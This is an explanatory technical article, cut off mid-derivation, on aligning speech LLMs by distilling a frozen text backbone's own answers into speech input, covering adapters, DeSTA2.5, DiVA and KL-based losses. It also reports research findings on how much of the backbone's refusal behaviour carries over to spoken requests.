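# Aligning voice assistants by distilling a text model's own answers into speech input

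## What a speech model can inherit from its text backbone

A speech LLM is a large language model that takes speech as input and answers in text, and in some systems also in speech. Like any language model, it produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. Developers rarely train a speech LLM from scratch. They start from a text model already trained to follow instructions, be helpful and refuse harmful requests, and add components that let it accept sound.

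That trained behaviour is usually called alignment. Cross-modal distillation is a way to carry it over to speech, in which developers train the speech LLM so that its answer to a recording matches the text model's answer to the transcript. Researchers have gathered millions of judgments about which of two typed answers is better, but very few about answers to speech. The method is attractive largely because, if the speech LLM can learn the behaviour by imitation, developers avoid the cost of gathering those judgments again for speech.

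### Encoder, adapter, backbone

A typical speech LLM has three parts, according to *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field. The audio encoder turns the sound wave into a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that summarise the audio moment by moment. The adapter, which many papers call a connector or projector, converts those vectors into ones the text model can take in. The backbone is the text model, which writes the answer.

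Most of the difficulty is in the adapter. A text model looks up each token in a table to get a vector. The adapter bypasses the table and supplies vectors directly, which the backbone then processes in the same way. It also has to shorten the sequence. The encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser that many of these systems borrow from, emits one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio, whereas people speak roughly one syllable every 150 milliseconds (Held, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*). Adapters range from very small to fairly large. *Alignment Is All You Need* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain two-layer network, while *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) uses a stack of transformer layers with 122 million parameters.

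The older alternative is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a separate text model answers it. A cascade keeps the text model's alignment as long as the recogniser gets the words right, because the text model still receives the kind of input it was trained on. But the transcript drops most paralinguistic cues, meaning what a voice conveys beyond the words, such as tone, emotion, age or accent.

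It is less clear that speech LLMs make good use of those cues. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared several speech LLMs with cascades built on the same backbone, so that any difference had to come from the handling of audio. When sorting news stories by topic, Ultravox, an open speech LLM built on Llama 3.1 8B, agreed almost completely with its matching cascade (0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. On recognising emotion in television dialogue, where access to the voice ought to help, the three open-weight speech LLMs scored between 30% and 44%. A cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger backbone than some of theirs, scored 52% from the words alone.

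Evidence on bad audio is mixed. Billa mixed loud background chatter into the recordings and found that the Whisper cascade lost at most 4.2 percentage points, while speech LLMs lost up to 12.7. *AudioChatLlama* (Fathullah, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had found the reverse. On questions where its cascade's recogniser got 37.5% of the words wrong, human judges accepted 40% of the cascade's answers and 52% of the speech LLM's. That result comes from 50 questions, which the researchers had grouped by how badly this particular recogniser did. The recogniser was also trained on far less data than Whisper, so recogniser quality probably explains most of the disagreement.

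### What training leaves in a text model

A text model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, often with something unhelpful, false or toxic. Two further training stages change that. Instruction tuning trains the model on written requests paired with good answers. A modest number of examples can be enough. *BLSP* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2023) used 52,000 to turn Llama-2-7B into an instruction follower. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, in which people or a model acting as judge have chosen the one they prefer, and makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind.

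Both stages adjust the model's weights, which changes its next-token probabilities for the same prompt. Neither adds a list of rules or a separate filter. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) documents that safety training often alters mainly the first few tokens of the answer, enough to produce an opening such as "I can't help with that", which the model then continues in the same vein. How deep the change goes depends on the method. In the comparison in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, acted mostly on the opening tokens, while supervised training on augmented data spread its effect more evenly. Much of a speech LLM's inherited safety may therefore depend on whether the first few words of its answer come out right.

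Repeating preference training for speech would need data that hardly exists. For text, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, most of them labelled by models under human guidance. For spoken dialogue, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a training set of about 11,600 pairs in *SDiaReward*. These pairs compare human recordings with synthesised copies, and stiff written-style dialogue with a looser spoken rewrite, so they provide information about naturalness but almost none about helpfulness or harm. Larger speech sets tend to come from models. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes 165,700 pairs whose candidate answers a dialogue model generated from telephone conversations.

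Human judgments of audio are slow to collect. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate the same pairs of answers as either text or synthesised speech. A trial took 136 seconds on average in audio and 79 seconds in text, and both formats needed about nine raters per item for reasonably reliable average ratings. With nine raters each, 100 prompts would take around 34 hours of rater time in audio.

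Reusing text judgments for spoken answers is not obviously safe either, since readers and listeners favoured the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Some of that disagreement is noise, and it shrank when the researchers counted only prompts with a clear winner. Both groups read the preceding conversation as text and differed only in whether they read or heard the answers, so the result is a warning mainly for systems that speak their answers. If a speech LLM answers in text, people read its answers, as they did the answers in text preference data.

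Recordings with transcripts, by contrast, are plentiful, because speech recognition has needed them for decades. Fathullah and colleagues drew on a corpus with 45,000 hours of English audiobooks. Such a corpus contains speech but no answers to it, so the inheritance approach uses the text model's own answers.

### The claim as a formula

Let a be an audio recording, x its transcript and y a possible answer. Text mode gives the answer a probability P(y | x), read as "the probability of y given x", and speech mode gives it P(y | a). The claim under test is that, for every answer y,

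P(y | a) = P(y | x)

This requires more than giving the same most likely answer. If the text model refuses a certain request nine times in ten, the speech LLM should also refuse the spoken version nine times in ten. The right-hand side has to refer to the backbone as it was before any speech training. Otherwise a speech LLM could satisfy the equation by getting worse at both text and speech. Cuervo and colleagues treat the loss on text separately, as forgetting.

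The idea appeared in 2023, when Wang and colleagues called it behaviour alignment and Fathullah and colleagues called it modal invariance. Zhou and colleagues later treated it more formally, distinguishing equality under one particular instruction, such as "translate this", from equality with no instruction. They hold that equality with no instruction implies equality under every instruction, but this doesn't seem to follow. A text model might reply "4" to both "what is two plus two?" and "what is three plus one?". An adapter that confused the two questions would then pass the test without an instruction but fail when the user asked for a translation of the question. A safer version puts the instruction i on both sides, P(y | i, a) = P(y | i, x), and requires the equation to hold for every instruction a user might give.

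No real system will satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers need a measure of how far off it is. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = Σ P(y | x) · ln [ P(y | x) / P(y | a) ]

The sum runs over all outcomes y. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. Suppose a harmful request arrives and only two things can happen at the start of the answer: it opens with a refusal or it does not. Text mode opens with a refusal with probability 0.9 and speech mode with probability 0.6. Then

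KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23 nats

A real model spreads its probability over every token in its vocabulary. Grouping tokens can lower the divergence but never raise it, so the full divergence at that position is at least 0.23. The value also depends on which distribution is the reference, and using speech mode gives about 0.31 for the same probabilities.

The example also shows how an average can mislead. If the answer is 100 tokens long and the two modes agree perfectly on the other 99, the average divergence is about 0.002 nats per token. That looks like near-perfect matching, even though the chance that the answer does not open with a refusal has risen from 0.1 to 0.4.

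### Two meanings of "alignment"

Papers on speech LLMs use the word "alignment" for two unrelated things, sometimes in the same sentence. One is being helpful, following instructions and refusing harm, as described above. The other is getting audio inputs to act on the backbone as the equivalent text does, which "cross-modal matching" describes more clearly. Zhou and colleagues describe the standard recipe as cross-modal alignment, then supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation. The alignment in their title is the first step. The steps they leave out include preference optimisation, which most people outside the field would call alignment. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise describes a first stage that aligns speech with text and a second that trains on listeners' preferences.

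The inheritance claim is that good matching between speech and text is enough to align a speech model whose text backbone is already aligned. The claim sounds like a tautology if this matching is confused with alignment itself. A speech model matched perfectly to a badly behaved text model will also behave badly, and a well-behaved backbone is of limited use if the adapter garbles requests.

### Why a frozen backbone can still behave differently

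Many developers freeze the backbone, training the adapter and sometimes the encoder while leaving the text model's weights unchanged. Freezing guarantees that the model handles typed requests as it did before, with no forgetting. But its alignment may not carry over to speech, even though the weights that hold it have not changed.

A speech model can keep its text backbone's weights without inheriting its behaviour, because an answer depends on the input vectors as much as on the weights. Instruction tuning and preference training shaped the backbone's behaviour on sequences of vectors from its own token table. A speech adapter can output any vector, including ones far from every entry in the table, and the text model's training does not specify how it should respond to those.

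Wang and colleagues trained two adapters that differed only in their training target, keeping both Whisper's encoder and the instruction-tuned Llama-2 frozen. The first was trained to make the combined system write out the transcript. It recognised speech well, with 3.7% of words wrong on a standard test of clean read speech, but scored 0.0 on all five test sets for translation, intent and sentiment. ChatGPT, acting as judge, found none of its answers to general questions acceptable, against 94.5% for the same backbone reading the transcript. Just before the backbone began to answer speech input, its internal state was nearly the same whichever instruction preceded the speech. The adapter had apparently learned to produce vectors that acted as an instruction to transcribe, overriding the user's instruction. With the second adapter, trained on the text model's continuations of each transcript,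 88.5% of answers were acceptable.

So the training target matters a great deal, and unchanged weights are no evidence of unchanged behaviour. Safety results are consistent with this. The survey *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025) reports that audio models often comply with harmful spoken requests that they refuse as text, and that they are considerably less safe than their backbones. These results do not isolate the cause, because developers of some audio models also retrain the backbone, so forgetting and unfamiliar inputs may both contribute.

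### The same-answer assumption

The approach assumes that a request should get the same answer whether someone types it or says it. Fathullah and colleagues assume this for any two inputs with the same meaning. Held and colleagues, whose system DiVA is the best-known attempt to train an adapter on this principle, assume only that a model "should respond similarly to audio and text for most inputs".

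How much a speech model can inherit from its text backbone depends on the task. A useful test from Billa is whether the audio still tells you anything about the right output once you have the transcript. The audio adds almost nothing for a factual question, so it is safe to assume the transcript is enough, but it can add nearly all the relevant information for detecting sarcasm. Refusing harmful requests seems closer to answering factual questions, since the harm is usually in the words, which makes it a promising behavior to inherit. There are exceptions, such as a question about medicine doses in a small child's voice.

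## Making training targets from the text model's own answers

Under the same-answer assumption, a developer can turn any transcribed recording into a training example by using the text model's answer to the transcript as the target. When the text model is the speech LLM's own backbone, that answer is called a self-generated target.

### From a recording to a training example

The published recipes vary, but the procedure is roughly this:

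1. Collect recordings that have transcripts and, where possible, labels such as the speaker's emotion or age.
2. Describe each recording in a line of text. The simplest recipes use the transcript alone.
3. Add a prompt, such as "What can you hear from the audio?", or add nothing.
4. Give the text to the backbone and save its answer.
5. Give the backbone the recording instead, through the encoder and adapter, with the same prompt. Adjust only the adapter, so that the saved answer becomes more probable.

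Step 5 uses the ordinary loss for training language models. If y₁ … yₙ are the tokens of the saved answer, i is the prompt and a is the audio, then

loss = − Σ ln P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, i, a)

with the sum running over all n tokens. The backbone's weights stay fixed, so the adapter can lower the loss only by changing the vectors it passes on.

This is hard distillation, in which the student learns to copy the words the teacher produced. In soft distillation, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

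In hard distillation, the teacher's sampling temperature affects what the student learns. Sampling at temperature T raises every next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales. At a temperature of 1, the saved answers appear as often as the text model would give them, so over many examples the loss pulls P(y | a) towards P(y | x). Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely. If two tokens could open an answer, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, then at a temperature of 0.05 the odds of the second against the first are (0.4 / 0.6)²⁰, or about 0.0003, and nearly every saved answer opens with the first. If that token begins a refusal, a text model that refuses a borderline request six times in ten will supply training answers that almost always refuse. Low temperatures give less noisy targets, but they don't preserve the proportions that the inheritance equation requires.

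### Early versions, 2023 and 2024

The method dates from 2023. For BLSP, Wang and colleagues prompted their Llama-2 model to continue each transcript in under 40 words. They chose continuation because it resembles the next-token prediction used in pretraining and favours no particular task. They made 8.8 million pairs of recordings and continuations from three speech-recognition datasets, though results stopped improving after about 6 million.

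A sensible continuation does not depend on every word of the recording, so an adapter can convey only the gist. When asked to repeat the speech, BLSP got 10.4% of words wrong on clean read speech and 23.1% on TED talks. Wang and colleagues then made a tenth of the training examples plain repetition, with the transcript as the target. The error rates fell to 6.4% and 8.1%, and translation improved too. The share of acceptable answers to general questions barely changed, from 88.5% to 88.3%, although training the adapter only on transcript targets had destroyed instruction following.

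Models also picked up unintended habits from these targets. Although BLSP was trained only on English speech, it could understand some Mandarin, German and French, since both Whisper and Llama-2 are multilingual. But it always replied in English, because all its training continuations were in English.

For AudioChatLlama, Fathullah and colleagues dropped the instruction. They put the transcript where a user's message would go and saved Llama-2-chat's reply, taking the most probable token each time. Their recordings were audiobooks cut into pieces of up to 20 seconds, so many of the transcripts made little sense as messages. One fragment reads like the end of a signed proclamation, and Llama's reply was that it could not provide a forged signature. Most replies began with an apology or a guess about what the user meant.

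Fathullah and colleagues argue that nonsensical exchanges are harmless, since the aim is only for the audio to produce the same reply as the text. That seems right for matching replies, but an adapter trained this way is trained on few requests that people would actually make. If the text model refuses innocent sentences, the speech LLM learns to refuse them too.

They measured the match with perplexity, which expresses how predictable a text is to a model. For an answer of n tokens,

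perplexity = exp( − (1/n) Σ ln P(yₜ | the input and the earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 means its probabilities averaged one half, using the geometric mean. On audiobook test recordings, Llama's perplexity on its own replies was 1.383 given the correct transcript and 1.544 given the recording, while the best cascade reached 1.575. On synthesised trivia questions, perplexity was 1.273 with the correct text, 1.422 with speech and 1.709 with the best cascade. On both sets, using speech instead of the correct text raised log perplexity by about 0.11 nats per token.

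Here too, a small average can hide a serious error. When asked about the historian Joseph Scaliger, AudioChatLlama gave a biography of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, even though the cascade's speech recogniser transcribed every word of the question correctly.

BLSP and AudioChatLlama made their training targets from transcripts alone, so the targets didn't depend on how the speaker sounded. *DeSTA2* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added voice information to the text. It represented each recording as a line such as "How are you? (Gender: Female, Emotion: Happy)", with details taken from dataset labels or specialised classifiers. Llama 3 8B received the line with one fixed prompt, "What can you hear from the audio?", and its reply became the target. The training set had only 155 hours of audio, and the adapter had 22.3 million trainable parameters.

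The same researchers tried other targets made from the same information and tested each on Dynamic-SUPERB, a set of 48 speech classification tasks. Accuracy was 33.1% when the target was the descriptive line itself, about 50% when the larger Llama 3 70B wrote question-and-answer pairs, and 56.8% with the backbone's own replies. It was lowest, at 7.2%, when the backbone wrote the targets under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that guided it in writing captions. The model trained on those targets tended to ignore the user's question and produce a caption. Having the backbone write the targets is apparently not enough if it writes them under instructions that are missing when the speech LLM trains.

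### The DeSTA2.5 recipe

*DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the recipe. It uses 50 public datasets with about 7,000 hours of audio, of which some 5,400 hours are speech and the rest environmental sound and music. It replaces the single prompt with a pool of 4,000 prompts for speech and another of 3,000 for sound and music. Some prompts ask for a description, some ask for a reply in character, and others are open questions, such as where someone made the recording. Pairing each clip with several prompts produced about 5 million triplets of audio, prompt and answer. Llama 3.1 8B wrote all the answers at a temperature of 0.05, so each target is close to the model's most likely reply.

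The backbone is the same Llama 3.1 8B and the encoder is a Whisper model, both with frozen weights. Only the adapter is trained, and it has 131 million of the system's 8.8 billion parameters. It uses 64 learned query vectors to draw information from four layers of the encoder and passes 64 vectors to the backbone. Training took five days on eight GPUs.

In one example, a woman says "If not me, then who?" The text description includes her words, sad tone, very low volume, slow speed and normal pitch, and the clip's three-second length. Given this description and a prompt to briefly state the core of the clip, Llama answers "A melancholic, introspective tone, questioning one's identity and purpose." This answer becomes the target.

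During training the backbone receives the same prompt but no description. The spoken words only weakly hint at sadness, so to make "melancholic" a likely second word, the adapter has to pass on whatever else in the recording signals it. The answer leaves out the speaker's sex, volume and speed, so this triplet does little to train the adapter to convey them, though a different prompt on the same clip might.

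Lu and colleagues also gave the same text to two other models. Qwen2.5 quoted the woman's words and listed her volume, speed and pitch, while Gemma 3 wrote that she was expressing sadness and questioning her worth. All three models, including Llama, gave reasonable answers, but Llama would not have written the other two.

For speech, the backbone can also receive a transcript from Whisper. The backbone looks up the transcript's tokens in its usual embedding table, and the resulting vectors follow the 64 from the adapter. When the system is in use, a small detector checks each clip for speech, and Whisper transcribes only the clips that contain it. With this option on, DeSTA2.5 is partly a cascade. The user's words arrive as text, which the backbone was trained on, and the adapter mostly has to supply the rest. That probably makes the system more reliable, but it is weaker evidence that an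 adapter alone can convey a request to the backbone. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AzeroS*, raise a related objection, that the DeSTA systems depend on an external recogniser and so cannot support spoken interaction natively.

### Changing only the writer

Lu and colleagues also ran the most controlled test so far of which model should write the answers. They used the same recordings, descriptions and prompts from 500,000 samples of their dataset, but had different models write the answers. Every version had the same architecture and trained for ten epochs (passes through the data). They also computed the perplexity of each set of answers under the backbone that would train on it, to measure how unlikely that backbone was to produce them.

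The table gives accuracy in percent on three tests. Dynamic-SUPERB is the classification set described above. MMAU asks multiple-choice questions about speech, sound and music. The multi-hop questions in SAKURA require outside knowledge as well as listening, for example to decide whether the animal in a recording is a mammal.

| Backbone | Who wrote the answers | Perplexity | Dynamic-SUPERB | MMAU | SAKURA multi-hop |
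|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | itself | 1.61 | 66.10 | 54.40 | 61.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | itself, one prompt only | 1.58 | 61.71 | 50.10 | 49.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.20 | 69.44 | 52.00 | 67.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 3.54 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | 4.85 | 58.18 | 47.50 | 32.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | itself | 1.27 | 69.94 | 57.30 | 68.65 |
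| Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA | itself | 1.61 | 66.52 | 55.50 | 64.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA | Qwen2.5 7B | 3.54 | 69.43 | 55.60 | 52.85 |

A perplexity of 1.61 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.62 per token, and 3.54 to about 0.28. Llama trained stably on its own answers. It began to produce repetitive or nonsensical text after the fourth epoch when trained on Qwen2.5's answers. It did not collapse when trained on Gemma's answers, but it stopped improving early.

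Lu and colleagues explain the collapse by noting that the adapter always has to map sounds to meanings, but if another model wrote the answers, it also has to get the backbone to write in an unfamiliar style. Because the backbone is frozen, the adapter can do this only through the vectors it supplies. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on transcripts, its vectors came to act as an instruction to transcribe. Poor answers cannot explain the collapse, because Qwen2.5 did very well when it was itself trained on the same answers.

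A second measurement supports this account. Lu and colleagues compared the backbone's internal state after a recording with its state after sentences such as "The speaker is a male", and took the closest sentence as the answer. With Gemma's targets, this method identified the speaker's sex 83% of the time, but asking the model directly worked only 62% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The adapter had conveyed much of the information, but the model could not use it properly in an answer. With Qwen2.5's targets, the two figures were 59% and 28%, so little of the information had come through. With Llama's own answers as targets, they were 93% and 91%.

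However, perplexity does not predict the damage very well. Gemma's answers had higher perplexity under Llama than Qwen2.5's but did less damage. Three outside sources of answers are too few to show what else matters.

Training on answers from Llama 3.1 70B raised accuracy by about three points on Dynamic-SUPERB and six on SAKURA, but lowered it by about two on MMAU. The trained model also followed typed formatting instructions slightly less well. A developer who only wants high scores on audio tests could reasonably use a bigger model from the same family to write the answers. That is a worse choice for inheriting alignment, because the 70B model may not refuse the same requests as the 8B model or help in the same way, and the inheritance equation refers to the backbone that will be answering.

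The single-prompt variant isolates the effect of prompt variety. Llama wrote those answers too, and their perplexity was just as low, but accuracy was lower on every test in the table, with the largest drop, 11 points, on the multi-hop questions. DeSTA2 beat the speech models of its time with one prompt, but with the number of samples fixed at 500,000, varied prompts clearly help.

The last two rows use LoRA, which changes a model's behaviour by adding small trainable matrices to its existing layers, here about 9 million parameters in total. When Llama trained on its own answers, LoRA made little difference. When it trained on Qwen2.5's answers, LoRA prevented the collapse and raised accuracy on Dynamic-SUPERB to 69.4%. But the multi-hop score was 12 points lower than that of the LoRA model trained on its own answers. The ability to follow instructions also fell by about 10% relative to the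 text backbone, compared with 2.5% for the model trained on its own answers. Once the backbone could change, it apparently picked up Qwen2.5's style at the expense of the general behaviour that developers want to inherit.

Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect with different models. They compared training Qwen3-8B on answers written by the older Qwen2.5-7B with training it on its own answers. MMAU accuracy was 54.7% with the older model's answers and 60.6% with its own. On MMAU-Pro, a harder successor, it was 40.5% and 48.3%. Accuracy did not collapse with the older model's answers, perhaps because the two models come from the same family. Given both results, the backbone is the natural choice to write the training answers when the aim is to keep its behaviour, unless a developer has a specific reason to use another model.

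### Leaving out the prompt

Shao and colleagues argue that prompting the backbone during training limits what the adapter learns to convey. If the prompt is always a request to transcribe, the loss does not penalise the adapter for leaving out emotion. Without a prompt, they argue, the adapter has to convey everything, because no instruction indicates which information will matter.

One experiment compared three kinds of target on about 3,500 hours of speech, with Qwen2.5-7B as the frozen backbone. The targets were the transcript, the backbone's reply when instructed to produce something like a transcript, and its free reply to the transcript alone. On VoiceBench, a set of spoken requests covering knowledge, reasoning and safety, the overall scores were 22.3, 57.9 and 68.7, respectively. The backbone scored 77.5 when given the same requests as plain text. Refusal rates on the harmful requests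 were 3.5%, 96.0% and 98.3%. An adapter trained only on transcripts would probably just repeat a request, so the 3.5% refusal rate does not mean that the model helped with the rest.

These results favour free replies, but they are weaker evidence against prompts in general, because the instruction in the second condition was narrow. In a later experiment on words and voice together, Shao and colleagues compared no prompt with a broad one that asked the backbone to describe everything it could hear. VoiceBench scores were 72.3 without the prompt and 72.2 with it. On the multiple-choice part of AIR-Bench, which tests speech and voice understanding, the averages were 77.7 without it and 75.1 with it. Most of the harm seems to come from narrow targets. Lu and colleagues' finding that many prompts beat one fits this reading, though neither experiment compares thousands of varied prompts with none.

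Free replies are also limited to the details that the backbone includes without being asked. Qwen2.5-7B suits the method because it tends to summarise its input at length. When Shao and colleagues added a system prompt asking for natural, concise conversation, the model's replies left out details such as the speaker's age, so the targets could no longer teach them. The researchers had to bring back an explicit instruction to recover those details.

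*Alignment Is All You Need*, by Zhou and colleagues, extended the prompt-free method from speech to all kinds of audio. Its text descriptions are captions, mostly from public sound and music datasets, with about 10% extra speech data described by transcripts and voice labels. Qwen2.5-7B receives each caption as a user message and generates a reply of up to 512 tokens at a temperature of 0.6. In training, the user's turn contains only the audio, and only a small projector (31 million parameters in the Whisper version) is updated.

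The replies can be odd. Given a caption about a man's voice and a running engine, Qwen suggested that he might be checking the oil or the tyre pressure. Given a caption of a rock ballad, it offered advice on developing the song. None of this is in the audio, but as with the audiobook fragments, the projector only has to make the model reply to the audio as it would to the text. A short system prompt also tells the backbone to act as a listener while it writes the answers, but training uses no system prompt. This is more awkward, because the projector has to make up for the missing prompt as well as replace the caption. A similar mismatch seems to have ruined the captions in the DeSTA2 experiment, though training evidently still worked here.

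Zhou and colleagues say that their models match or surpass systems with much heavier training, which is partly true. Their best version, trained on 1,600 hours of audio, scored 80.8% on the sound questions in MMAU, against 79.6% for Audio Flamingo 3, an open model trained on 54,400 hours. It also scored slightly higher on MMAU-Pro, 52.8% against 51.7%, but lower on MMAU as a whole, 68.2% against 73.3%.

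It did worst on speech. The Whisper version scored 60.4% on MMAU's speech questions, while Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model of similar size, scored 70.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the small share of speech in their data and to captions with too little information about the speech. Training the projector further on speech questions with answers raised the speech score to 65.5% but lowered the sound and music scores by more than four points each. Using seven times as much of the original mix changed MMAU averages by no more than about two points and lowered the Whisper version's speech score to 52.6%, though scores on open-ended questions rose for some encoders.

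The most direct evidence on inheritance is the instruction-following part of MMAU-Pro, where the Whisper version scored 72.6% and the best of the other open models scored 61.3%. This is expected if a frozen backbone keeps its abilities. But the test may be small, since six configurations in the paper all scored exactly 67.74%, so the eleven-point gap could reflect only a few items. The benchmarks also mostly pair an audio clip with a written question, so they measure how well a model understands audio, and much less whether a spoken request gets the same answer as it would in text.

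The paper is more convincing on what happens when the backbone changes. When Qwen3-8B generated its own training answers, it scored about the same on MMAU as Qwen2.5-7B (60.6% and 61.2%), with no other change to the recipe. Switching models takes a modest amount of compute. Zhou and colleagues trained a projector in about 46 hours on eight GPUs, and Lu and colleagues estimate that another model could generate a dataset the size of theirs within a day on one GPU. The saved answers also become outdated if a developer retrains the text model to refuse something new, so the safest course is to generate them again.

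## Training an adapter to match the text model's output

A saved answer, the training target in hard distillation, records only the words the text model wrote on one occasion. In soft distillation, a developer runs the text model during training, so the adapter can learn from the probabilities behind those words. If the text model opens with a refusal nine times in ten, every soft distillation example contains that proportion, whereas hard distillation conveys it only across many saved answers.

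On average, the two methods push the adapter the same way. If P is the text model's distribution and Q is the speech model's, the average loss in hard distillation is

− Σ P(y) ln Q(y) = − Σ P(y) ln P(y) + KL

The adapter cannot change the first term on the right, which is the entropy of the text model's answer. If P is 0.9 and Q is 0.6, the loss is 0.551 nats, of which 0.325 is entropy and 0.226 is the KL divergence. Hard distillation leads to the same result but learns from noisy samples, so it should need more examples.

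*BLSP-KD* (2024), a follow-up to BLSP, applied soft distillation to speech by minimising the KL divergence between next-token predictions for speech and for text. Its adapter cuts the recording into segments, one for each text token. DiVA, the Distilled Voice Assistant, adjusts the input vectors as well as the output and replaces the KL divergence with a simpler loss.

### DiVA's parts and training run

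Held and colleagues released DiVA in July 2024. The version of their paper published at ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference, adds comparisons with two rival systems, tests of the adapter's design and a check on the choice of backbone. It also corrects the spacing of Whisper's vectors from 40 milliseconds in the 2024 preprint to 20.

The backbone is Llama 3 8B Instruct and the encoder comes from Whisper large-v3. Both stay frozen. The adapter is a modified copy of Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the transcript, which other speech LLMs usually discard.

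Whisper's decoder normally reads the transcript so far and uses cross-attention to find the part of the audio that holds the next word. If A is the sequence of encoder vectors, cross-attention computes

softmax( Q (K A)ᵀ / √d ) · (V A)

Here K and V are learned matrices, d is the length of each query vector, and each row of Q is a query that produces its own weighted average of the audio. DiVA replaces the partial transcript with 448 learned query vectors. These are the same for every recording, so the adapter always passes 448 vectors to the backbone, however long the recording. A final layer converts them to the width of Llama's input vectors. The adapter starts training with Whisper's K and V, so it already has some ability to find words in sound.

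The training data is the English part of CommonVoice 17, which has just over 3,500 hours of speech from 93,725 volunteers reading sentences aloud on their own devices. Training ran for 4,300 steps of 512 recordings each, about two passes through the data, and took 12 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips.

These figures suggest that DiVA was trained on fewer than 3,500 hours of speech. It processed 2.2 million recordings in two passes, so about 1.1 million were different, and they would have to average more than 11 seconds to total 3,500 hours. The transcripts in the evaluation set average 15 tokens, which take roughly five seconds to read aloud. Even 3,500 hours is less than 1% of the 370,000 or more used to train Qwen 2 Audio, the strongest open competitor in most of the tests.

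DiVA trains its adapter without saved answers. For each recording, it runs the frozen Llama once on the transcript and once on the adapter's 448 vectors. Two losses measure the difference between the two runs, and training changes the adapter to reduce it.

### Matching the input and the output

The input loss compares the adapter's vectors with the ones that Llama's own token table gives for the transcript. If the transcript has N tokens with embeddings t₁ … t_N, and the adapter's vectors are a₁ … a₄₄₈, then

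input loss = Σ ‖ tₙ − a₄₄₈₋N₊ₙ ‖

where the sum runs from n = 1 to N and ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance, also called L2 distance. For a 15-token transcript, a₄₃₄ should match the first token, a₄₃₅ the next, and so on up to a₄₄₈. Held and colleagues use the last vectors because each vector in Whisper's decoder can draw on the ones before it, but not on later ones. Correcting the end of the sequence therefore trains all of it.

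Most of the vectors have no assigned target. Across 16,411 CommonVoice recordings, the longest transcript had 39 tokens, which leaves at least 409 vectors free for every recording. Held and colleagues say these leave room for tone and other paralinguistic cues. But neither loss has a target that depends on how the speaker sounds, and Held and colleagues acknowledge that DiVA can learn only vocal signals related to the words.

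Even a perfect input loss would not make speech mode identical to text mode, because Llama would still read more than 400 free vectors before it reached the words.

The output loss works at the other end of the backbone. Llama's last layer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers, at each position. Multiplying h by the output matrix O, which has one row for each of about 128,000 tokens, gives a score for every token, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities:

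z = O h,  P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u)

DiVA's output loss is the distance between the hidden states in speech mode and text mode:

output loss = ‖ h_speech − h_text ‖

Held and colleagues compute it at only one position, where the model is about to write the first token of its answer.

### What the lemma proves

Their justification is a short lemma stating that any adapter that minimises this distance also minimises the KL divergence. The proof relies on O being the same frozen matrix in both modes. Equal hidden states then give equal logits and equal probabilities, so the KL divergence is zero, its minimum. The reverse need not hold, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

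This proves that the two losses share a minimum if the adapter can make the hidden states exactly equal. A real adapter will only get close, and the two losses can rank imperfect adapters differently.

Suppose the hidden state has just two numbers. The logit for a refusal is four times the first number, the logit for any other opening is always zero, and the second number affects neither. In text mode the first number is 0.55, which gives a refusal probability of 0.9. Adapter A makes the first number 0.45 too low, so the probability falls to 0.6 and the KL divergence is 0.23. Adapter B gets the first number right and the second wrong by 1, so its output probabilities match text mode exactly and the KL divergence is zero. The distance loss favours A even though B has the lower KL divergence. In Llama's much larger matrix, every direction probably has some effect on the logits, but some will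 matter much more than others.

An inequality fills part of the gap. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, studied how the same model weights give slightly different probabilities when different software runs them. Their bound holds for any two sets of logits. If ε_v is the difference in the logit of token v between speech mode and text mode, then at a temperature of 1

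KL ≤ (max ε − min ε)² / 8 ≤ (max |ε|)² / 2

The KL divergence is therefore at most half the square of the largest logit difference. To see why, move gradually from the text logits to the speech logits by adding sε, with s rising from 0 to 1, and define

F(s) = ln Σ exp(z_v + s ε_v)

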